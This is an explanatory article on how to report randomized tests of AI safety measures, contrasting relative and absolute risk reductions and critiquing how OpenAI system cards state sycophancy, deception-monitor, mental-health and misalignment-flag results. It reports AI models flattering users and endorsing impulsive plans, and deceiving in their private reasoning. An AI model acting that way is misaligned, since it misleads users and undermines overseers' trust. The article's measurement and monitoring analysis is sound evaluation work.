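# Reporting absolute and individual effects of AI safety measures tested on live users

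## What does a randomized test of a safety measure show?

Companies often change the chatbots and other AI systems they offer to the public, sometimes to make them safer. A mitigation is a change that the developer hopes will reduce harmful outputs, such as further training of the underlying model, a filter on its answers, or a rule that sends delicate conversations to a different model. A harmful output is a response that a grader, either a person or a second AI model, judges to break a stated policy or standard.

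Developers' expectations are a poor guide to whether a mitigation works. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, report that about two-thirds of the promising ideas that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft tested on live users failed to improve the metric they targeted. Most of their examples concern clicks and revenue, but there is no obvious reason to expect safety ideas to succeed more often. Developers therefore run deployment trials, which the industry calls A/B tests. They give the mitigation to a random selection of live users, leave others on the old version, and count the harmful outputs in each group. They usually publish a single percentage, which does not by itself show how much the mitigation does for a particular kind of user.

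### How users end up in two groups

Random assignment keeps outside events and users' own choices from being mistaken for the effect of a mitigation. The two groups, or arms, run during the same weeks, and nothing about a user influences which arm that user is placed in. If a developer instead switched the mitigation on for everyone and compared this month's harm with last month's, a fall might be due to the mitigation, but it might also be because the school term ended and teenagers left, or because a frightening story dropped out of the news. If users chose the new version for themselves, a difference in harm might arise because cautious users were more likely to choose it.

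In practice, software assigns users with a short calculation instead of a coin toss. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) describes the method built at Wish, an online shop. The software joins the experiment's ID to the user's ID and applies a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. One part of the number determines whether the user enters the experiment, and another part determines whether they get the old version (the control arm) or the new one (the treatment arm). Because the number doesn't change, a returning user gets the same version as before.

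As Li and colleagues point out, random assignment balances the arms on characteristics the company has recorded and on those it hasn't. The unrecorded ones are the reason to randomize, because a developer could match two groups by hand on age or country, but not on loneliness or how readily people take a chatbot's advice. If harm is rarer in the mitigation arm by more than chance can explain, the mitigation is the only systematic difference left to account for it.

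Random assignment is easy to get wrong. Under Wish's first algorithm, users in the control arm of one experiment were more likely than chance to be in the control arm of another, so the effect of one change could distort the measured effect of the other. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment that was meant to have equal arms but ended up with 821,588 users in control and 815,482 in treatment. The gap is small, but chance alone would produce one that large only about twice in a million tries, so their system declares such a result invalid. The same companies also run A/A tests, in which both arms get the identical product. About 5% of those comparisons should be statistically significant at the usual threshold, and a different rate suggests a fault.

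A trial can involve just a small share of users. The experiment in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), on a platform called TipTop, put 1% of users into the treatment arm. The experimenter fixed both arms at the start and left out anyone who joined later. Users had agreed to such tests in the platform's terms but did not know they were in this one, which helps because people may behave differently when they know someone is watching.

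### Two outcomes for every user

Statisticians define an effect in terms of two potential outcomes for each user. For a given user and month, Y(0) is the outcome without the mitigation and Y(1) is the outcome with it. Each equals 1 if the user would receive at least one harmful output during the month, and 0 otherwise. The individual effect is the difference between the two. If a user has Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0, the mitigation prevents a harm.

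The trouble is that each user spends the month in one arm only. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference": nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, and so nobody can observe the effect on that person, which puts hard limits on what a trial can reveal about any one user. Holland's way out is to settle for an average, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

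average of [Y(0) − Y(1)] = (average of Y(0)) − (average of Y(1))

Each term on the right of this equation involves only one of the two outcomes, so different people can supply them. We observe Y(0) for users in the control arm, and because they were assigned at random, their average is a fair estimate of the average Y(0) for everybody in the trial. Users in the mitigation arm do the same for Y(1). Subtracting one average from the other estimates the average effect, even though nobody has observed the effect on any single user. Masoero, Hains and McQueen (2023), in *Leveraging covariate adjustments at scale in online A/B testing*, describe this plain difference in means as still the standard estimator on many testing platforms. They subtract control from treatment, but for harms it is more convenient to subtract treatment from control, so that a successful mitigation gets a positive number.

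The argument has conditions, which Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues (2021) set out for medicine in *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials*. Randomization meets some of them, but it does not guarantee that the treatment is one well-defined thing. If a developer ships a new filter together with a new model and a new interface, the trial measures their combined effect, not the filter's alone. Randomization also does not guarantee that one user's outcome is independent of which version other users have. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) argues that this assumption fails in the large majority of online experiments that compare machine learning models. With a chatbot, it could fail if the developer kept retraining both versions during the trial on feedback from both arms, because the control arm would then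 no longer show what happens without the mitigation.

Analysts can also undo the randomization by accident, because random assignment makes the arms comparable only at the start. A strict filter might annoy some heavy users so much that they leave in the first week. Comparing only the users still active at the end of the month would then make the filter look better than it is, because some of the people most exposed to harm would be missing from one arm. Hoogland and colleagues therefore consider only intention-to-treat effects, which compare people by the arm they started in, whatever they did afterwards.

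A trial can only detect effects on the outcomes it measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update whose problems were missed in A/B tests. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after tests in which a small number of users seemed to like the new version. The updated model turned out to be markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The A/B tests had lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. Better randomization would not have helped, because it only makes the comparison fair for the outcomes that a developer records, such as thumbs-up ratings.

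### Four numbers from one trial

Suppose a developer tests a filter for one month on 200,000 users, half of them in each arm. At least one harmful output reaches 1,000 of the 100,000 users without the filter (10 in 1,000) and 400 of the 100,000 users with it (4 in 1,000). Four standard figures can be calculated from these results. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* (Kent, Rothwell and colleagues, 2010) defines them for patients, and the definitions apply easily to users.

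| Measure | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | A user's chance of harm in the period without the mitigation | 10 per 1,000 |
| Relative risk reduction | Share of the baseline risk that the mitigation removes | (10 − 4) ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Absolute risk reduction | Baseline risk minus risk with the mitigation | 10 − 4 = 6 per 1,000 |
| Number needed to treat | Users who must get the mitigation for one fewer to experience the harm | 1 ÷ 0.006 = about 167 |

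The absolute reduction is the baseline risk multiplied by the relative reduction, so you can't work it out from the percentage alone. If the baseline had been 10 in 100,000, the same 60% reduction would have meant 6 fewer harmed users in 100,000.

The number needed to treat is the easiest of the four to misread. Its exact value here is 166.7, which becomes 167 under the rounding-up convention of Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM). Root and Smeeth (2017), in *NNTs and NNHs*, complain that people give such numbers too concrete a meaning. On their more careful reading, if 167 users with risks like those in the trial had the filter for a month, on average one fewer of them would receive a harmful output than among 167 similar users without it. Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo (2026), in *Relative risk reduction is not enough*, insist that a number needed to treat always come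 with its time window, here a month, because the figure for one year differs from the figure for five. Root and Smeeth also cite evidence that lay people have trouble with the measure, so "six fewer per 1,000 users", which carries the same information, is probably safer.

Zaitoon and colleagues supply a real case of how different the figures can sound. In a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide, 4.8% of patients on placebo and 3.8% of those on the drug had a major cardiovascular event over a median of about 16 months. That is a relative reduction of about a fifth. It is also a difference of one percentage point, or one event fewer for every 100 patients or so. (The trial's margin of error left room for no effect at all.)

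### Absolute is not the same as individualized

People often confuse two distinctions, perhaps because those who ask for absolute figures often want them for individuals. The first is one of scale: an absolute effect is a number of users, and a relative effect is a fraction of the baseline risk. The second, between average and individualized effects, concerns whose risk is described. A conditional average effect is the average absolute reduction among users who share certain characteristics. An individualized estimate is a conditional average effect that uses many characteristics at once and serves as the best guess for a user who has them. As Hoogland and colleagues note, it still describes a group of people with the same profile and is not truly individual. A developer can also express the reduction for such a profile on the relative scale.

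To see that the distinctions are independent, take the invented filter again, and suppose that the developer can predict each user's risk from information that predates the trial. To keep the arithmetic short, let there be only two kinds of profile. A fifth of users have a high-risk profile, and among them the filter cuts harm from 30 to 15 per 1,000. Among the other four-fifths it cuts harm from 5 to 1.25 per 1,000. The overall rates are still 10 and 4. The developer could now publish any of four results:

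| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all users | 60% lower risk | 6 fewer harmed per 1,000 users |
| Individualized, for a high-risk profile | 50% lower risk | 15 fewer harmed per 1,000 such users |

All four are true, but they leave different impressions. In percentage terms, the filter helps high-risk users least, at 50% against 75% for everyone else. In absolute terms, they gain four times as much, 15 per 1,000 against 3.75. The average absolute effect, 6 per 1,000, is not the expected benefit for either kind of user. Reporting the effect for high-risk users only as a percentage gives 50%, which hides that they gain most.

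OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users. These figures belong one small step down this table, still in the left-hand column. Using data about users doesn't by itself make an estimate individualized, either. Masoero and colleagues use customer data in their calculations to get a more precise average.

### Why the methods come from medicine

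Medicine adopted randomized tests before AI safety did. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* credits R.A. Fisher with inventing randomization in the 1920s and 1930s and his friend Austin Bradford Hill with bringing it to clinical trials. Doctors then noticed that a trial yields an average over many patients, while a doctor has to decide about one. Kent and colleagues recall that when the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane urged the profession to rely on randomized trials, critics objected that averages were no basis for treating an individual. *The R.O.A.D. to precision medicine* quotes Hill himself conceding that trials do "not tell the doctor what he wants to know".

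The question mattered in practice because treatments also do harm. Zaitoon and colleagues cite a trial of aspirin in people with type 2 diabetes, in which the drug prevented serious vascular events in 1.1% of patients and caused major bleeding in 0.9%. When benefit and harm are this close, a doctor needs to know which patients are likely to benefit more than average. Mitigations have side effects too, mainly over-refusal, when a system refuses a harmless request or gives a weaker answer to it. Medicine has spent decades developing methods for this problem but hasn't fully solved it. In October 2026, Zaitoon and colleagues were still calling for absolute figures to be reported routinely.

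Those methods should transfer reasonably well, since A/B tests and clinical trials share their statistical roots, and they may be needed even more online. *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects* observes that a trial's generalizability and its applicability to one patient "move in opposite directions". The more varied the participants, the less clear it is to whom the average applies. A trial that samples a chatbot's whole user base has very varied participants, but it can also have a great many of them. Kohavi and colleagues describe experiments with over a million users each, enough to study segments of users that a typical medical trial could not. However, the final results of these experiments usually rest on only one or two weeks of data, while many medical trials need far longer follow-up. A harm that builds slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, could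 easily take longer than that to appear.

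## How do AI developers report such results today?

Since August 2025, OpenAI has published a series of safety results from live use, mostly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The designs range from randomized trials to simple before-and-after comparisons. OpenAI gives only a percentage for some results and full rates for others, so the series is a good test of how much a reader can work out from what a developer publishes. The series covers only one company, and other developers may do better or worse.

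### One percentage for free users, another for paid

OpenAI reported that in early A/B tests, the main GPT-5 chat model showed 69% less sycophancy for free users and 75% less for paid users than the latest GPT-4o. This was progress, because OpenAI's tests before the failed April update lacked a good measure of sycophancy.

OpenAI graded a random sample of the assistant's responses, so its figures are based on the share of sycophantic responses and don't show how many users received one. OpenAI also didn't report the starting rate for either group. Without those rates, readers can't calculate the absolute reduction in each group or tell which group had the larger one.

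The percentages suggest that paid users did. But let F be the share of responses to free users that were sycophantic under GPT-4o, and P the same share for paid users. Free users gained more in absolute terms if

0.69 × F > 0.75 × P, which means F ÷ P > 0.75 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 1.087

So if the free baseline was more than about 8.7% higher than the paid one, the ranking reverses and free users benefited more. In an invented example, if 40 of every 1,000 responses to paid users were sycophantic, GPT-5 would have removed 30 of them. For free users, it would have removed 27.6 per 1,000 if their baseline was also 40, and 34.5 if it was 50. Free and paid users presumably want different things from a chatbot, so a gap of that size would not be surprising, though the paid baseline could as easily be the higher one.

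OpenAI gave no sample sizes or margins of error, so we can't tell whether the two percentages really differ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it graded 10,000 responses in each arm for each kind of user, and that 4% were sycophantic under GPT-4o. The 95% confidence intervals would then run from about 62% to 75% for free users and from 69% to 80% for paid users, so chance could easily explain the whole difference.

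The same card also reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of test messages: 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the new model. OpenAI chose messages that could elicit a bad response, so 0.145 is not the rate that ordinary users encountered. The 69% and 75% figures also don't isolate the effect of the training against sycophancy, because the treatment arm got a whole new model.

OpenAI reported its results on deception better in the same card. It ran a monitor over the private reasoning of two models in conversations representative of real use, and the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning model. From these rates, a reader can calculate a relative reduction of 56%, an absolute reduction of 27 per 1,000 responses, and one fewer flagged response for every 37. OpenAI does not describe the comparison as randomized, and the rate of flagged responses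 may differ from the rate of actual deception.

OpenAI reported that, in an internal test set, 81% of the responses its monitor flagged were actually deceptive, and that the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive ones. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, an invented figure that fits the published ones fairly well for o3. These false alarms make up a much larger share of GPT-5's flags than of o3's, because GPT-5 has fewer real deceptions. Correcting for the monitor's errors gives true deception rates of roughly 4.6% for o3 and 1.3% for GPT-5. The relative reduction rises from 56% to 71%, while the absolute reduction changes less, from 27 to about 33 per 1,000 responses.

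### Rare conversations and a missing rate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an October update to ChatGPT's default model, developed with more than 170 mental health experts. Its main reported result is that responses falling short of the desired behavior became 65% to 80% less common. Unusually, OpenAI published these percentages alongside estimates of how many people have sensitive conversations of this kind.

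| Signs in the conversation | Fall in undesired responses | Users showing signs in a week | Messages showing signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 65% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 65% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 0.15% | 0.03% |

It is tempting to read the third column as a baseline risk, but it counts people who show signs of distress, whether ChatGPT answered them well or badly. The absolute reduction for an average user is a product of three numbers:

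share of users who have such conversations × their chance of an undesired response before the update × relative reduction

OpenAI supplied the first and the third. The middle one is missing, and it could be almost anything.

The Decoder, a technology news site, converted the first number into people: with roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 who may show signs of psychosis or mania. If one in ten of them would have received an undesired response in a given week, a 65% reduction spares about 36,000 people. If it was one in a hundred, the same reduction spares about 3,600. (Both baselines are invented, and the sum assumes that a 65% fall per response means a 65% fall per affected person, which need not be true.)

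The published shares put a rough ceiling on the benefit. If every user who shows signs of psychosis or mania had been getting undesired responses, a 65% reduction would help 650 in every 1,000 of them, but fewer than 5 in every 10,000 users overall. An average over all users would therefore be nearly useless for judging what the update did for people in crisis.

The design is weaker than that of the sycophancy test. OpenAI compared recent live traffic with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, and does not describe the comparison as randomized. For self-harm, it says it observed the fall while rolling out both the improved model and additional safeguards. Around the same time, it began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. The 65% fall could reflect several of these changes together, or a change in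 who was using ChatGPT and what they talked about.

A reader can't get the missing rate from the company's offline tests either, because they use fixed conversations instead of live users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for both versions of the model on deliberately difficult conversations. On mental health, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% to 92.6%, so unacceptable ones fell by about 90%, well above the 65% in live traffic. On two self-harm tests, they fell by only 44% and 47%, well below the live figure. The percentage evidently depends heavily on which conversations are sampled. It also depends on which models are compared and who rates the responses. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired mental health responses from the new model, but they were comparing it with GPT-4o.

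Some of the reporting in the October post is good. OpenAI named the version it was comparing against, noted that the three groups of users overlap, and warned that its estimates might change materially. It also explained that rare events are hard to count because even an accurate detector can flag more people by mistake than correctly when only one person in 10,000 is affected. Finally, it reported that the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable, which limits the reliability of any figure based on their judgments.

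### Randomized tests without numbers

About two weeks after that post, OpenAI published A/B results for the same kinds of conversation. An A/B test is the right design, but the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) contains only the direction of each effect and how confident the company was in it. On emotional reliance, for example, the reasoning model improved, with high statistical confidence. The faster Instant model seemed to do worse than the October version, with low confidence, though it still did better than the August one.

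OpenAI gave its reason: undesired responses are so rare, and the A/B tests so small, that the measurements have "wide error bars". It is easy to see how this happens. Suppose one response in 100,000 is undesired and each arm produces a million responses. Each arm can then expect about 10 bad ones. If the new model halved the rate, the trial would find about 10 against 5, but two identical models would produce a gap of at least five nearly a third of the time. (These numbers are invented too.)

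That is a good reason to avoid a confident headline, but not to leave out the numbers. With a count of bad responses in each arm and a margin of error, readers could have seen how large a regression the test could have missed. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the possible regression at all, when it could have published only the results that looked good.

Reports of A/B results became even shorter in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), from March, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on offline self-harm tests, but that OpenAI saw no rise in bad answers about self-harm in "online experimentation", meaning tests on live users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) extends the same statement to mental health and emotional reliance. Neither card gives a rate, a sample size or a margin for these online results.

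The statement that undesirable responses had not increased in live testing mattered most in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on updated versions of that model, presented it as a counterpoint to a statistically significant drop in simulated self-harm conversations. The share of acceptable messages in those conversations fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the share of unacceptable messages tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%.

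Both findings could be right. The simulated users are adversarial, and a model might get worse with them while behaving just as well with ordinary people. But a live test too small to detect an increase in harm would also show none. In the invented trial above, even a doubling of bad responses, from about 10 to about 20, would often not be statistically significant. Readers can't judge whether "no increase observed" is evidence of safety unless they know how large an increase the test could detect. OpenAI did at least publish the unfavorable offline result and promise to investigate the disparity.

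### What "improved by 50%" could mean

Other percentages have an unclear scale as well as a missing baseline. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes changes that help ChatGPT notice when risk builds up over a long conversation or across several. It states that "safe-response performance improved by 50%" in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. For risk that emerged across separate conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52% respectively.

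These are results from internal tests on conversations written to resemble high-risk situations, so they would not yield a live baseline in any case. But the 50% does not even settle how much safer the model became on the test. Here are four invented results that would fit it:

| What rose or fell by 50 | Safe responses | Fall in unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, in relative terms | 20% to 30% | 12.5% (from 80% to 70%) |
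| Safe responses, in relative terms | 60% to 90% | 75% (from 40% to 10%) |
| Safe responses, in percentage points | 40% to 90% | 83% (from 60% to 10%) |
| Unsafe responses, in relative terms | 80% to 90% | 50% (from 20% to 10%) |

The first two rows use the most natural reading of the phrase, and even under that reading unsafe responses could have fallen by anywhere from an eighth to three-quarters. You can infer little about the bad outcome from a percentage improvement in the good one unless you know the starting rate. Reporting the safe-response rates before and after would have resolved this. OpenAI did check for a side effect, and reported that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary responses with and without the added safety context.

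A month later, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported a result from live traffic. It says that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Here the measure is clear, but the starting rate is again missing. A 71% fall means 7.1 million fewer flagged responses per billion if the starting rate was 1%, but 710,000 fewer if it was 0.1%.

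With billions of health messages a week, random error is probably a minor concern. The before-and-after design is a larger one, because people may have asked easier questions in June than in April, and a larger sample would not correct for that. A developer could have addressed this by keeping a small random group of users on the older model for those two months, although giving people worse health information to get a cleaner estimate is an obvious ethical problem.

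Bare ratios also appear in reports on tests of AI agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports in its overview that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Taken alone, "half as many" could mean 5 flags against 10, which would be weak evidence that Astra behaves better. It could also mean 500 against 1,000, in which case the evidence would be strong and the problem more common.

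### Both scales together

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has the most complete results of this kind, though they come from a simulation rather than a live trial. Before release, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, and an automated grader labeled the replies. OpenAI estimated, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy.

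Two categories changed by more than seemed likely by chance. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and disallowed mental health responses fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. The percentage changes are about equal, but the absolute rise is about twice the fall, with 20 more violations per 100,000 turns in the first category and 10 fewer in the second. Whether the overall result is worse depends on how serious each kind of violation is, but a reader given only the percentage changes could not tell that the rise was larger.

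OpenAI also disclosed limitations of its figures. It counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing several categories at once, so one of the two changes could well be a false alarm. The simulation's estimates of the older model's rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. That error is not negligible compared with a 1.4-fold rise, though OpenAI compared one simulation with another so that shared errors would tend to cancel. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI excluded any with images or other media.

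The card's figures are per conversation turn and can't be converted to figures per user, since 20 extra violations could reach 20 people or just one. They are also estimates of what the model itself writes, and other safeguards might block some of that before anyone sees it.

OpenAI gave both scales and argued that although the relative increase in sexual content was notable, the absolute rate remained low and the model met its safety bar. This is reasonable, but a low rate can still mean many violations at ChatGPT's size, since an extra 0.02 percentage points adds 200,000 per billion turns. If a low absolute rate makes a 40% increase less alarming, it must also make a 40% decrease less impressive. The same applies to the 69%, 71% and 80% reductions that the company had announced without any rate of bad responses. Readers could judge both the good and bad results in the July card this way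 because it gave the rates for both.

### Results for particular kinds of user

The GPT-5 card separates free and paid users, which follows how OpenAI sells its product. Age is probably a better guide to who is at risk. In August 2026, OpenAI began publishing separate tests for users under 18, and it holds the model to stricter standards for them on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. Similar sections appear in the Astra card and in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update.

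The August results show why a percentage change needs a margin of error even when both rates are available. On eating disorders, the score rose from 0.635 for the previous ChatGPT model to 0.808 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the score is the share of acceptable responses, unacceptable ones fell by 47%. But OpenAI found no statistically significant differences, so it described the model's performance for under-18s as broadly comparable with that of earlier models.

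These are offline tests on difficult cases, and OpenAI warns in the Astra card that they do not estimate how often such responses occur in typical use. The tests can show that a model handles a hard conversation with a teenager better than its predecessor. To say how many fewer harmful outputs a teenager can expect in a month, OpenAI would also need to know how often teenagers have such conversations and how often the old model handled them badly.

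## Why can one percentage reduction mean different things for different users?

The same percentage reduction does more for a user whose risk was already high. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes probably has a much lower risk than someone who talks to it every night about wanting to die. If a mitigation cuts both risks by 60%, the second person's risk falls by much more in absolute terms.

### Benefit depends on baseline risk

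As noted earlier, the absolute reduction is the baseline risk multiplied by the relative reduction. If R₀ is a group's risk without the mitigation and R₁ its risk with it, this is the identity

R₀ − R₁ = R₀ × (R₀ − R₁) ÷ R₀

For any group of users and any mitigation, the absolute reduction in risk is by definition the baseline risk multiplied by the relative reduction. Two groups with different baseline risks therefore can't have both the same relative reduction and the same absolute reduction, unless the mitigation does nothing. If the relative reduction is constant, the absolute reduction rises in proportion to the baseline risk.

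An invented platform has 100,000 users. In a given month, 90% of them have a 0.1% risk of receiving at least one harmful output, 9% have a 1% risk, and the remaining 1% have a 20% risk. A mitigation removes 60% of the risk in every group.

| Monthly baseline risk | Users | Harmed without it | Harmed with it | Fewer harmed per 1,000 | Share of total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90,000 | 90 | 36 | 0.6 | 23.7% |
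| 1% | 9,000 | 90 | 36 | 6 | 23.7% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 52.6% |
| All users (average 0.38%) | 100,000 | 380 | 152 | 2.28 | 100% |

A developer could truthfully report a 60% reduction, or 2.28 fewer harmed users per 1,000. But that average is nearly four times the benefit to nine-tenths of users, and about a fiftieth of the benefit to the highest-risk users. The number needed to treat is 439 overall, 1,667 in the lowest-risk group, and 9 in the highest-risk group.

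The riskiest 1% of users receive about 53% of the benefit because they had about 53% of the original harm (200 of 380 cases). When the relative reduction is the same for every group, each group's share of the benefit equals its share of the original harm. The other 99% of users still receive nearly half the benefit, so a developer that protected only the riskiest group would miss a lot of preventable harm. Even with the mitigation, the riskiest users face an 8% risk, which is 80 times what the typical user faced without it.

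The equal 60% reduction is an assumption, and the filter may work less well for the riskiest users if their conversations are long and strange. Even if it were much less effective for them, they would still benefit most. If it removed only 10% of their risk, their risk would still fall by 20 per 1,000, more than three times the reduction for the middle group. Their relative reduction would have to fall below 3% before the middle group benefited more, and below 0.3% before the safest group did.

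Kent and colleagues gave a milder example in their 2010 proposal on reporting medical trials. A hypothetical treatment lowers every patient's risk by 25%, but the number needed to treat is 20 for the highest-risk quarter of patients, 100 for everyone else and 50 overall. They add that differences in risk mathematically imply differences in absolute effect, whether or not the relative effect varies. This is slightly too strong, because the absolute effect would be constant if the relative effect were inversely proportional to risk, though that is unlikely.

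### How much does risk vary in medical trials?

Risk on the invented platform is very skewed. The best evidence on whether real distributions are similarly skewed comes from medicine. Kent, Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Risk and treatment effect heterogeneity*, reanalyzed 32 large trials with 180,291 patients, mostly trials of treatments for heart disease and related conditions. For each trial, they built a model that predicted a patient's risk from characteristics recorded at the start, such as age and blood pressure, but not from the treatment received. They then sorted the patients into four equal groups by predicted risk.

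In the median analysis, patients in the highest-risk quarter had the bad outcome 4.3 times as often as those in the lowest, and this ratio ranged from 1.8 to 50.7 across analyses. The patient in the middle of the distribution usually had a lower risk than the average, typically 86% of it, because a few high-risk patients pulled the average up.

The benefits varied as well. In 18 comparisons, one treatment did significantly better than the other overall. Across these, the median absolute risk reduction was 4.7 percentage points in the lowest-risk quarter of participants and 9.0 in the highest-risk quarter. The two groups' reductions differed by more than 10 points in a quarter of the comparisons. The relative effect changed significantly with baseline risk in only one of the 18.

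It would be easy to conclude that relative effects are usually constant, but Kent and colleagues warn against this. A trial's results are often compatible with a constant relative effect and also with a constant absolute effect, even though both can't be true when risks differ. They regard a constant relative effect as a "useful convenience". (Whether it stays constant from one deployment to another is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

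A trial of integrated care for people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, shows how imprecise such evidence can be. According to *Integrated care in patients with atrial fibrillation*, the relative effect on the rate of death was constant across risk levels. Under usual care, 4.6% of the lowest-risk quarter and 31.0% of the highest-risk quarter died during about two years. The program reduced these figures by 3.3 and 12.0 percentage points, or 72% and 39% in relative terms. The estimate for the lowest-risk group is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 7.0 points. A 39% reduction in that group would be about 2 points, which is well inside the interval and so consistent with a constant relative effect.

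Sometimes the relative effect clearly differs from person to person. Huber, Beilstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses*, reanalyzed the Third International Stroke Trial, which tested the clot-dissolving drug alteplase. Of the 3,010 patients in their analysis, 35.7% were alive and independent after six months. The drug made no clear difference to this figure overall (−1.5 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −4.9 to 1.9). But its effect varied with patients' predicted probability of a good recovery, by more than chance could easily explain (P = 0.0003). The drug may have helped patients with poor prospects and harmed those with good ones.

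This pattern differs from the one in the invented platform because no single relative effect applied to everyone, and the near-zero average may have hidden effects in opposite directions. The algebra still holds within each group, using that group's own relative reduction. Huber and colleagues also found that splitting patients by age or sex alone revealed much less of the variation than splitting them by predicted risk, because the age and sex groups overlapped heavily in risk. Separate results for free and paid users could miss variation for the same reason.

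The risk of harmful AI outputs may well be spread more unevenly across users than the risk of these medical outcomes is across patients. Kent and colleagues found that risk was most unequal when the outcome was rare and the model predicted it well. For an outcome that affects 10% of patients, with a good prediction model, they would expect the highest-risk quarter of patients to have about 13 times the risk of the lowest-risk quarter. Bad outcomes in their trials affected between 3% and 63% of patients. Many harmful outputs are far rarer, so applying the same pattern to them is speculative. We also can't be sure in advance that a user's risk is predictable.

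### Risk accumulates over messages

Users also differ in how much they use the system. Suppose each response has the same small chance p of being harmful, and that responses are independent, so that one harmful response makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a single response is harmless is 1 − p. The chance that all n responses are harmless is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Therefore

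chance of at least one harmful output = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a mitigation cuts p from 0.1% to 0.03%, a 70% reduction per response. The table shows the effect on users who send different numbers of messages in the period and receive one response per message.

| Messages | Risk without it | Risk with it | Relative reduction per user | Fewer harmed per 1,000 users | Harmful outputs avoided per user |
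|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.0% | 69% | 66 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 25.9% | 59% | 373 | 0.7 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 77.7% | 22% | 216 | 3.5 |

The mitigation works equally well on every response, yet the relative reduction in a user's chance of receiving at least one harmful output falls from 69% to 22% as users send more messages. For a user who sends 5,000 messages, the mitigation cuts the average number of harmful outputs by 70%, from five to 1.5. But most such users still receive at least one, so they still count as harmed.

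The absolute reduction grows with use up to about 1,700 messages, where it reaches roughly 418 per 1,000 users, and then shrinks. So the users with the highest baseline risk do not gain most on this measure, even though they avoid the most harmful outputs. The absolute reduction still equals the baseline risk times the relative reduction (99.3% × 22% gives about 22 percentage points), but the relative reduction per user varies with use even when the reduction per response is constant.

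The difference hardly matters for light users, because when n × p is small, the chance of at least one harmful output is close to n × p and so also falls by almost 70%. It matters a great deal for heavy users. For example, if the sycophantic responses behind OpenAI's 69% and 75% figures were common enough for most heavy users to receive several a month, the share of those users who received at least one could have fallen by much less than those figures.

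### What changes if harms cluster

The formula assumes that harmful outputs fall at random, like rain on a pavement. In reality, they probably cluster in particular people and conversations.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users who send 100 messages each, 100 of the 100,000 responses are harmful on average. If every response has the same risk, about 95 users receive at least one harmful output. If instead ten users have a 10% risk per response and everyone else has none, the expected number of harmful outputs is still 100, but they all go to those ten users. A mitigation that cuts the risk per response by 70% reduces the number of affected users from about 95 to about 30 in the first case. In the second, the number falls by only about 5%, from ten to about 9.5 on average. Each of the ten users now receives three harmful outputs on average instead of ten, but a count of affected users would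 barely reflect that improvement.

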